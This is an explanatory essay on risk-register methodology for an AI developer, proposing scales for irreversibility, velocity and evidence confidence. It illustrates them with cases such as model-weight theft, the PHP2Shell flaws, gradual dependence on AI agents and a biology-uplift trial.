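*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) also treats irreversibility and catastrophe separately. Sunstein wants regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm to buy an "option" to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, he wants special precautions against the worst case.

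### Two scales in use

Conservationists already have a scale with a reversibility test. The Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT), published by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2020), classifies alien species (species that people have moved to new places) by the worst harm they have done to native species there. Its five levels are Minimal Concern, Minor, Moderate, Major and Massive. The top two both involve the local extinction of a native species. The impact is Major if the native species would probably return without extra human help within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, once the alien species was gone, and Massive otherwise.

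An earlier version of EICAT required assessors to judge whether people could reverse the damage in practice, for example by eradicating the alien species and reintroducing the native one. Volery, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT)*, explain that this was unrealistic because the studies assessors relied on usually didn't discuss reversibility, which made the answers uncertain and subjective. When assessors judge reversibility now, they assume the alien species is gone, whether or not anyone could remove it.

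The change raises some ratings and lowers others. An extinction that used to count as irreversible because nobody could afford to eradicate the invader is now rated Major if the native species could return unaided. An extinction that used to count as reversible because people could reintroduce the native species is now rated Massive.

An AI register could usefully adopt the fixed time limit, which different assessors can apply in the same way, but it should not assume that the cause has gone. If assessors had to imagine that every stolen copy of a model had disappeared, theft of the weights would look easy to reverse, even though the surviving copies make it permanent.

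The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is closer to what an AI developer needs. It is a non-binding method for assessing what AI systems could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA divides severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility. This division draws partly on the UN's principles on business and human rights. Assessors rate all three, along with probability.

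Users of HUDERIA assess reversibility by considering how far the people affected could return to a situation like their previous one, and how much effort this would take. The answer can differ between groups, because people with fewer resources often find it harder to recover. The Council of Europe also notes that delay can make a harm less reversible, which may be a reason to deal with it first. But HUDERIA lets users choose whether to combine the variables using numbers, words or rules, so two organisations could both follow it and rate the same harm differently.

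### A five-level scale with evidence for each level

The scale below is a proposal for a register like the imaginary developer's. It combines fixed time limits, as in EICAT, with HUDERIA's attention to the people affected. An owner who cannot produce the evidence for one level has to use a higher one.

| Rating | Recovery | Evidence the owner must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, within a month, using existing staff and equipment | A drill or real incident in the past year that met this limit |
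| 2 | Full, within a year, using money already set aside or insurance | A costed plan and proof of the funds |
| 3 | Full, within ten years, using outside help or new money | A comparable harm that people repaired in that time |
| 4 | Partial, within ten years | A comparable harm that people partly repaired or that partly faded, with a note of what stayed lost |
| 5 | Little or none within ten years | None |

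Applied to the hard cases, the scale gives these ratings:

| Case | Rating |
|---|---|
| Week-long blackout, mainly an economic loss | 1, if the operator has rehearsed the recovery |
| Leaked passwords | 1, if the company has reset them all in a drill |
| Leaked medical records | 5 |
| More than 50 deaths | 5 |
| Published or stolen model weights | 5, or 4 if the owner can show that the danger fades |
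| Benefit payments run by AI agents | 1 at first, 5 by the end |

The irreversibility scale shows a difference between entries that a product score hides. In the invented register, the service outage scores 15 and the theft of the weights scores 10, but their irreversibility ratings would probably be 1 and 5. The scale can also show when slow dependence on the agents has become harder to reverse, provided the government tries to run payments without them for a month each year. The first time it failed, the dependence could no longer be rated 1, and officials would be warned while some of the old skills still existed.

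The scale's ten-year limit is arbitrary, and a new kind of harm may get a 5 because it has no comparable case, even if people could repair it fairly easily. A false story about one person that never quite goes away would score 4 or 5, well above an outage that affects millions of users. So the rating is a poor guide to priority unless the reader also looks at the impact.

### Objections to a separate rating

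In a 2008 essay, Sunstein observes that irreversibility is often one aspect of how serious a harm is. Two hundred deaths are worse than two hundred illnesses largely because the dead do not recover. If a register's impact rating already counts deaths, multiplying it by an irreversibility rating counts their permanence twice.

The same problem can arise when losses are measured in money. Damage of $1 billion a year that takes two years to repair costs about $2 billion. If the damage is permanent and the owner discounts future losses at 5% a year, it costs about $20 billion. That total already includes the permanence, which is a good reason not to multiply the two ratings. But even with a perfect estimate of the loss, directors would not know whether they could learn something by waiting, or whether anything would be left to recover with, so a separate column is still useful.

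Sunstein also gives a reason, independent of totals, for including the column. When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it was unique and money can't replace it. He doesn't conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, since people regularly make trade-offs involving them. But a director who sees only "$10 billion" can't tell whether the company might destroy a factory or a species.

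Another objection is that everything is irreversible in some respect. Someone who plays tennis instead of working can never get that afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how people describe it. The scale reduces this problem by requiring recovery within a fixed time, but the owner could still choose a convenient description. After a leak of medical records, "restore the database" might score 1 and "restore the patients' privacy" might score 5. The entry should state what recovery would restore and for whom, so that a reviewer can challenge the choice.

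The most difficult objection is that precautions can be irreversible too. Sunstein's examples include money spent on cutting emissions, which nobody can get back, and a shift from fossil fuels to nuclear power, which could cause permanent harm. American courts that normally presumed in favour of halting environmentally harmful projects made an exception where halting one would do irreparable damage, for example by leaving diseased trees in place and letting the infection spread through a forest. For the same reason, Fisher concluded that uncertainty about the climate does not by itself show whether governments should invest in controls sooner or later.

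An AI developer can face the same difficulty. If it holds back a model that would have sped up the search for a cancer drug, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. The publishing example allowed for such losses by subtracting the first year's benefits from the value of waiting. A register often leaves them out, because it lists the risks of the company's activities and may have no entry for the risks of delaying them. The developer could add an entry for each major delay and rate its irreversibility on the same scale. If releasing the model and holding it back both get a 5, the directors can't choose between them on irreversibility alone and have to judge which loss is larger and more likely.

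## Velocity: whether harm arrives faster than a response

Someone has to stop an irreversible harm before it is complete, and that takes time. Velocity is how fast a risk goes from its trigger to serious harm, judged against the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the harm. Both times are measured from the trigger.

Suppose a thief gets into the imaginary developer's network and starts copying a model's weights, which takes six hours. An alarm goes off after ten minutes, the engineer on call needs twenty minutes to decide that it is real, and cutting the connection takes half an hour. The response takes one hour, so the developer has five hours to spare. But if the alarm goes off on a Friday night and nobody reads it until Sunday, the response takes two days, and the same six-hour theft is over about 42 hours before the connection is cut.

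A slow harm can also arrive before the response does. If a harm takes a year and the response takes 18 months, the harm is harder to stop than the six-hour theft was for the developer with an engineer on call.

### Speed of onset in corporate risk management

*Risk and control velocity* (Parkin, 2022) traces the term "risk velocity" to a 2009 article for insurance practitioners and finds no agreed definition. The idea is at least slightly older. *Effective project risk management using the concept of risk velocity* (Osundahunsi, 2012) cites a 2007 Deloitte survey in which 70% of finance executives called risk velocity a core consideration, but only 11% had introduced it into their risk assessments.

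An influential version comes from COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting, finance and audit associations that publishes guidance on risk management. In a paper for COSO, Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, suggest rating risks for vulnerability and speed of onset as well as likelihood and impact. They define speed of onset as the time between an event and the point at which the company first feels its effects, and offer this illustrative scale:

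| Rating | Speed of onset |
|---|---|
| 5, very high | Very rapid, with little or no warning; instantaneous |
| 4, high | Days to a few weeks |
| 3, medium | A few months |
| 2, low | Several months |
| 1, very low | Over a year or more |

The scale has no level for hours, so a six-hour theft and a six-second failure would presumably both get a 5, although an engineer could stop only the theft. The scale also measures time only until the company first notices an effect, which may be long before or long after the serious harm. It leaves out how long the organisation needs to respond. The ability to respond is part of the vulnerability rating, along with planning and financial strength, so a reader has to combine the two ratings to judge whether harm would arrive before a response.

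Curtis and Carey rank risks by other criteria first, such as impact multiplied by likelihood, and then review the order in light of speed of onset. In their worked example, a company picks 12 of its 60 risks to report to the board. Four of the 12, including the arrival of local competitors, have the lowest speed rating.

### A scale that compares the two times

For the imaginary developer's register, a more useful scale would divide the response time by the time to harm. The bands below are a proposal:

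| Rating | Response time as a share of time to harm | What this means for controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Staff have time to try again if the first response fails |
| 2 | 10 to 50% | Staff can respond if the alarm works |
| 3 | 50 to 100% | Staff can respond only if nothing delays them |
| 4 | 100 to 1,000% | The harm comes first unless the developer speeds up the response or slows the harm |
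| 5 | Over 1,000%, or nobody would notice in time | Only prevention or an automatic control is fast enough |

With the one-hour response, the theft gets a 2 (one hour is 17% of six). With the two-day response it gets a 4.

The owner should measure the response time in drills, including one at a weekend, and compare the slowest realistic response with the fastest realistic harm, because averages can hide cases where the harm arrives first. If copying takes three to six hours and the drills took one to four, the average response takes 56% of the average copying time, for a rating of 3. The slowest response takes 133% of the fastest copying time, for a rating of 4.

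The owner also has to say where the time to harm ends. Parkin distinguishes the time to a risk's cause, impact, outcome and recovery. In this register, the time to harm should end when the consequence that determined the entry's impact rating occurs. Recovery belongs on the irreversibility scale.

The entry for a biological attack shows why the endpoint matters. A model can give a dangerous answer in seconds, but the user may need months to act on it. Suppose the user needs six months. If the developer's monitoring flags the conversation within a day, staff alert the police within a week and the police take a month to find the user, the response takes about 38 days, or 21% of the six months, and the entry gets a 2. If nobody monitors conversations, the entry gets a 5, even though the attack takes just as long.

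### A fast case: the PHP flaws of October 2026

Software flaws are a natural test of velocity because attackers try to use a flaw before defenders fix it, and AI can now help both sides. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026 the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to use such bugs to take over machines. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes about ten weeks of secret repairs that changed some 200 files. Details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP developers released the fixes the next day.

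The response time depends on which event it is measured from. The developers released fixes about a day after the leak, but only because they had been working since August. Those fixes came too late for the first known attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes. The security company OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fixes.

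A published fix also protects nobody until someone installs it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Japan's banks responded more quickly by going offline, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). A stopgap like this counts as an effective response if it holds until the repair is ready, so a register should record how long both the stopgap and the repair take.

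The attacks were less effective than many people had feared. On 22 October, Constantin reported that there had been millions of attempts and that, according to German, Dutch and Japanese officials, none had succeeded. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, dozens of experts told Greig (2026) much the same and argued that most published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

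No mass exploitation had been reported by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted", but on 4 November the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as "ravaging" servers.

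So this was a near miss at most, and it is weak evidence that defenders are now fast enough. Reliable attacks took longer to build than expected, which seems to be part of the reason there was little damage by late October. An owner who had entered "hours" as the time to harm would have been too pessimistic. But the security firm Trail of Bits already had a working, unreleased attack that its chief executive called "production-grade". If criminals had built the same attack first, "hours" might have been right.

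### A slow case: gradual loss of control

Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and notes that AI developers typically test their models for the sudden kind, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Chin includes gradual loss of control because it combines features the other risks lack and because people increasingly see it as a credible threat. It has no obvious trigger, so an alarm built for sudden events may never go off.

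In the earlier example, a government hands its benefit payments over to AI agents across a decade. If officials notice the problem in year six, take two years to agree on a remedy and need four more to train staff and rebuild the software, the response takes 12 years, or 120% of the ten years the harm takes. That earns a rating of 4, the same as the weekend theft. On Curtis and Carey's scale, the theft would get a 5 and the government's dependence on AI agents a 1.

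In a case like this, the response time also grows as experienced staff retire, so a government that measured it only once, at the start, would underestimate it more each year. Parkin proposes a companion measure, "control velocity", for the speed at which controls degrade, which can be as gradual as corrosion or as sudden as a burst pipe.

### Putting speed into the score

Several organisations and writers include velocity in the risk score. Wolters Kluwer's *What is risk velocity and should you track it?* (2021) gives two formulas: (likelihood + velocity) × impact, and (likelihood × impact) + velocity. Osundahunsi divides the product score by the number of days until impact to get an "urgency" value, so a score of 72 with 30 days to go has the same urgency, 2.4, as a score of 36 with 15 days to go.

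NVIDIA, the chip company, has published a formula for AI hazards. This is the 1-to-64 score that reviewers found hard to trace. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define it as:

frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2. Duration is 0.5 for a transient harm and 2 for a permanent one. Speed of onset is 0.5 for a gradual harm, 1 for rapid and 2 for instantaneous. Detectability scores highest for hidden faults, and predictability scores highest for random events. The company calls duration plus speed of onset "severity", though neither term measures how many people are harmed or how much they lose.

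The effect of these formulas is easiest to see in two entries with the same initial score. The service outage in the invented register scores 5 × 3 = 15. Suppose an entry for slow dependence on AI scores 3 × 5 = 15. The outage causes harm within a day, while the dependence takes ten years to do so.

| Method | Outage | Slow dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × impact | 15 | 15 |
| (Likelihood + velocity) × impact, using Curtis and Carey's scale | 30 | 20 |
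| (Likelihood × impact) + velocity, on a scale of 1 to 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Likelihood × impact ÷ days to impact | 15 | 0.004 |
| NVIDIA's severity term only | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Three of the formulas rank the outage above the dependence, although engineers can repair the outage within days and the dependence may be permanent. In NVIDIA's severity term, the dependence gets 2 for being permanent but loses that advantage because it is gradual. The full formula can restore the advantage, because a hidden fault scores 2 for detectability and an obvious one scores 0.5. If the two hazards were equally frequent and both scored 1 for predictability, the dependence would score twice as high as the outage. This is a strength of the formula, but it comes from rating how hard the harm is to notice, and the speed term still gives the outage a higher score.

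Favouring fast risks is a reasonable way to order work if the team will still get to the slower ones in time. Antoniadis (2026), in *Vectorised Dynamic Risk Management*, wants managers to be able to tell slow, high-impact threats from faster, smaller ones that need immediate action. If a team can deal with only one problem this week, and one is due in two months and the other in 18, it should usually start with the earlier one. But in a company where something urgent comes up every quarter, the slower risk could stay second on the list until it was too late. Dividing by days to impact can also give the wrong order, because it ignores how long a fix takes. A risk due in 30 days that takes 60 days to fix should come before one due in 15 days that takes an afternoon.

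Slow harms are often less dangerous because people have more chances to correct them. But if officials are likely to notice and reverse the dependence, its residual likelihood should already be lower, and subtracting points for slowness would count the same advantage twice. Adding points for speed can cause the same error, since a slow response should already have raised the risk's residual likelihood or impact. Temple University's *Steps in the Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Process* describes a method that could double count in this way. The university sensibly rates velocity and preparedness separately, but then combines them with likelihood and impact in one score.

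### What velocity should decide

The two times are most useful for working out how early a control must act. The latest someone can notice the problem and still stop it is the time to harm minus the time needed to decide and act. For the theft, deciding and acting take 50 minutes, so the alarm has to reach an engineer within five hours and ten minutes. For the benefit payments, they take six years, so officials have to notice by year four.

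If no realistic alarm would be early enough, the developer can prevent the trigger, let a machine or a junior engineer act without asking permission, or slow the harm. Simkin and colleagues list rate limiting, a cap on how much a user can do in a given time, as a control that reduces speed of onset. If the imaginary developer capped outgoing data so that copying the weights took 60 hours, even the two-day weekend response would arrive 12 hours before the copying finished.

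An entry's velocity rating doesn't determine whether it is serious enough to go to the board. A better alarm would change the theft's velocity rating without making the stolen weights any less dangerous. The slow-dependence entry should keep its score of 15 and go to the board now, with year four as the deadline for noticing the problem.

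## Confidence: how good the evidence behind a likelihood is

Confidence is a rating of how good the evidence behind an estimate is, separate from the estimate itself. An organisation can measure its response time in a drill, but it can't measure the likelihood of a catastrophe that way. Some likelihoods in a register come from long records and others are little more than guesses, but a product score doesn't reflect the difference.

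Suppose the imaginary developer adds two entries, each with a possible loss of $2 billion and a 1% chance of happening in a year. The first is a fire in the power transformer beside its main data centre. Owners of the same type of transformer have recorded 100 fires in 10,000 transformer-years. In the second, AI agents built on the developer's model shut down a bank's payment system, which has never happened. At a single workshop, nine employees put the chance at 0.1% and one put it at 9.1%, and the entry's owner averaged the ten estimates.

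| | Transformer fire | Payment shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Spread of plausible likelihoods | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.1 to 9.1% |
| Evidence | 100 fires in 10,000 transformer-years | Ten opinions from one workshop |
| Score | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

A wide spread often comes with poor evidence, but either can occur without the other. If all ten employees had read the same article and answered 1%, the spread would be zero, but the evidence would be no better. A developer that ran 100 careful tests and saw one failure would have good evidence, but the 95% range for the failure rate would still run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A register therefore needs to record the likelihood, the spread and the quality of the evidence.

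### How other fields rate evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Its authors follow a scheme from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. For each finding, they:

1. rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency;
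2. rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high;
3. use the resulting three-by-three grid to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high";
4. give a probability, normally only if confidence is high or very high;
5. write a "traceable account" of how they reached the rating.

No formula converts the grid's ratings for evidence and agreement into a confidence level. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report those two ratings without a confidence level.

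By this standard, the developer could publish its 1% estimate for the transformer but not for the payment shutdown. The standard is too strict for a register, because an entry without a likelihood has no score and might never reach the board. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should assess extreme risks, argues that people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

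Other parts of the IPCC scheme suit a register better. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to rate causes and effects separately. The developer might have high confidence that a thief who had its model's weights could run the model without safeguards, but low confidence in its estimate of the chance of theft. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. If the ten employees had talked first, the one who said 9.1% might have said 0.1% like the other nine.

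*Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scheme inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat.

*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, bars intelligence analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst would write that an attack is unlikely, then say in a new sentence that confidence in this judgement is low and why. Analysts base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of their sources. They express likelihood in seven bands, from "almost no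 chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). These bands are of little use for rare catastrophes because none of them covers a chance below 1%.

The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) reviewed this practice in a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024. It found that the agencies disagreed about what the levels meant, partly because ICD 203 had never defined them, and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". It also found that likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. For example, the made-up judgement "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes no sense if the analyst has low confidence in it, because nobody should be nearly certain on poor evidence.

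At the bottom of the scale, an owner who records a one-in-a-million chance with low confidence is also claiming, on poor evidence, to be nearly certain that the event won't happen. The claim may still be reasonable if records show that similar events are very rare, but those records are evidence and the owner should cite them.

Engineers have a more concrete test. Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, call uncertainty "significant" if at least one of these is true:

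- People don't understand the phenomenon well, or have no model that predicts it well.
- The analysis relies on strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.

Uncertainty is "minor" only if the analysis does well on all four criteria, and "moderate" if it falls in between. The analyst then checks how much the conclusion depends on each uncertain assumption. In an example from an offshore oil platform, an analyst has only a crude model of how leaking gas spreads. Flage and Aven would have the analyst report the chance of ignition and highlight the spread of the gas as a source of uncertainty in that estimate. This uncertainty matters little if only an unrealistically large error in the gas model could change the conclusion.

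Later versions call this rating "strength of knowledge". *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, a set of slides on the website of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, adds a fifth criterion, how thoroughly anyone has examined the knowledge. The slides also suggest checking whether anyone has tried to strengthen weak knowledge.

NUSAP, which the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published in 1990, records the spread of an estimate separately from the quality of the evidence behind it. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the payment shutdown, the numeral is 1, the unit is per cent a year and the spread is 0.1 to 9.1. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, here perhaps "a guess". The pedigree describes how people produced the number, and analysts score it from 0 to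 4 on several criteria in a table called a pedigree matrix. For empirical basis, 0 means crude speculation and 4 means something like a large set of direct measurements. Another common criterion, "proxy", is how closely what was measured matches what matters.

Averaging the pedigree scores would be a mistake for much the same reason that multiplying ratings in a risk matrix is. An estimate that scores 4 for empirical basis and 0 for proxy would average 2, even though many measurements of the wrong thing may be worthless.

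### A short form for a register

The form below is a proposal that combines these schemes. The owner answers five questions and gives a reason for each answer.

| Question | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| How much data is there? | Enough events or trials to support the estimate by themselves | None, only opinions |
| Do the data fit this risk? | They come from the current model and safeguards in realistic use | They come from an older model or a different kind of event |
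| How well do people understand the path to harm? | Tests or past cases support each step | Some steps are guesses |
| Do experts agree? | Independent estimates are within a factor of 3 | Estimates are over a factor of 10 apart, or there is only one |
| Has anyone tried to prove the estimate wrong? | An outsider has, and the owner has dealt with the criticisms | Nobody outside the team has |

Confidence is high if all five answers are strong, low if any is weak, and medium otherwise. This rule follows Flage and Aven, and it prevents a strong answer to one question from offsetting a weak answer to another. Confidence in the transformer entry would be high if an outsider had checked the fire records. Confidence in the payment entry would be low because there is no data and the highest estimate is 91 times the lowest.

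The register would then show the likelihood, the range, the confidence rating, the weakest answer and the event that would make the rating out of date. For the payment shutdown, the entry might be "1% a year; range 0.1 to 9.1%; low confidence, because there are no data; reassess before the next model release".

Most catastrophic AI entries would probably get a low confidence rating. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons: there is little historical data, developers don't fully understand how their models work inside, and a model's behaviour in the laboratory may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. If every catastrophic entry is rated low, the rating can't help directors rank them. But the weakest answers will still differ between entries, and the owner can use them to see what to find out.

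### What a clean record can support

Risk owners often justify a low likelihood by pointing out that the event has never happened. The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances the event has had to happen.

Suppose an event has a chance p of happening in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

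(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the chance per trial |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the shortcut gives 30%) |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If 300 trials pass without a failure, they support a claim that the chance of failure per trial is under 1%, but not a lower figure. If each trial is a year, ten years without a theft of model weights rule out only an annual chance above about 26%. Pooling five theft-free years from each of 20 developers would give 100 company-years and lower that bound to 3%. But the companies would have to be similar and their risks independent, and they might not be independent, since a thief with a new method might rob several companies in the same month.

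A bound on the chance of success per attempt is also different from a bound on the chance per year. Suppose testers try 300 times to get a dangerous answer past a model's safeguards and fail every time. The chance of success per attempt is probably under 1%. But if that chance is 0.1% and people make 1,000 attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

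The true chance may be far below the upper bound. A bank that has gone ten years without a robbery can reasonably put its annual chance of losing the vault's contents well under 26% if the vault is very thick, but the ten years alone don't support a figure below 26%. An owner who scores a risk below the bound needs an argument about how the harm would happen and what would stop it.

### When the argument could be wrong

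Arguments can produce very small numbers. If a thief would have to get past three independent controls, each with a 1% chance of failing, the chance of getting past all three is one in a million. But the controls might share a password. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an estimate like this is really the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall chance is:

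P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument about the controls is flawed, and a 1% chance of theft if it is:

(0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

The overall chance is about 11 in a million, and ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Adding another control to the calculation would bring the argument's figure down to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about ten in a million. To reduce the total much further, the developer would have to make a flaw in the argument less likely, for instance by having someone check that the controls are independent.

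One in 1,000 is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, ran for five years before two researchers noticed and fixed a serious gap in its safety argument. A workshop's reasoning is presumably wrong more often than a physics paper's.

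*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a chance below one in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When the stated chance is that small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but if an estimate is already one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also accept that the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is very hard to estimate. That estimate is the weakest part of the method, because someone who wants an alarming total can choose a high figure for it.

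Counting very small chances may seem to let anyone demand attention by imagining a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Neither reply gives a risk owner a probability to use, but together they suggest it is sensible to require that someone can describe how the harm would happen.

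The correction can be large even when the score stays the same. Suppose an owner estimates the annual chance of the biological attack in the invented register at one in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 5% annual chance of an attack in that case, the overall chance is about 0.5% a year. With harm of $1 trillion, the expected loss rises from $100 million a year to about $5.1 billion. The entry still scores 5 because both probabilities are under 1%.

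### What one good study supports

The entry for the biological attack depends partly on how much a chatbot would help someone with little training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in an unusually careful experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on laboratory tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

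Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A risk owner might take this as proof that AI doesn't help and enter "likelihood 1, high confidence" in the register.

The trial's results are weak evidence about whether AI helps. There were only nine successes in all, so the 95% range for the effect of AI runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did get further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model combining all the tasks gave a best estimate that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of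 about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful at this kind of laboratory work. It provides little evidence about experts. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. The trial also didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, which an owner would need to know to estimate an annual likelihood. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

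The evidence is also dated, because the trial ended in August 2025 and developers have released much stronger models since. Participants with AI struggled with one task because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer such errors. On the form, the trial would rate strong for outside scrutiny but, by December 2026, weak for fit with current models, so an estimate that relies on it gets low confidence.

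Ord and colleagues' equation can show how this affects a likelihood. In an example with invented figures, an owner puts the attack at 0.2% a year, partly because of the trial. Each new generation of models has a 20% chance of making the finding obsolete, and the chance of an attack would then be 3%.

| Generations since the trial | Chance the finding still holds | Likelihood of an attack in a year |
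|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 51% | 1.6% |

After two generations, the entry leaves the bottom likelihood band and its score doubles from 5 to 10, although nobody has discovered anything alarming. Better safeguards could lower the figure again, but the developer would need to test them on the new model. A confidence rating should therefore expire when a new model comes out, even if the register schedules the next review for later.

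### Does one probability already cover everything?

Many statisticians would object to a separate confidence rating. On the Bayesian view, a probability is how strongly someone believes something given everything they know, so it already includes all their uncertainty. The owner's 1% for the payment shutdown allows for the possibility that the chance is really 9.1%, and giving that possibility extra weight would count it twice.

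This is right for a single decision with nothing more to learn. The transformer fire and the payment shutdown each have an expected loss of $20 million in the coming year. If the developer cared only about expected loss, it should pay the same for a year of insurance against either one.

Flage and Aven accept much of the Bayesian view, including that probabilities are not themselves uncertain. They quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who called them "probabilities in the light of current knowledge". They still want the evidence behind a probability to be rated, because that knowledge can contain assumptions that turn out to be false.

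New evidence would also change the two 1% estimates by very different amounts. If the transformer catches fire, the record becomes 101 fires in 10,001 transformer-years and the estimate stays at about 1%. If agents shut down a payment system, the employee who said 9.1% looks much more credible than the nine who said 0.1%. If all ten were trusted equally beforehand, Bayes' rule raises the estimate from 1% to about 8.3%.

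This makes research into the payment shutdown much more valuable than research into the transformer, even though the two risks have the same likelihood. Suppose the developer could eliminate either risk with a control that costs $25 million a year. Each risk has an expected loss of $20 million, so neither control is worth buying. More research on the transformer wouldn't change that, since even a 1.2% chance means an expected loss of only $24 million. But a study that could show which employees were right about the payment system would have a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 9.1%. The developer would then pay $25 million to avoid an expected loss of $182 million, a net gain of $157 million. A 10% chance of that gain makes the study worth up to $15.7 million for the first year alone.

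A probability also covers only the possibilities that someone thought of. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) challenge the position that "probability is perfect" and question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes. A Bayesian can reply that the owner should include the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong, as Ord and colleagues do. That would improve the estimate, but judging how likely the argument is to be wrong still means judging the quality of the evidence.

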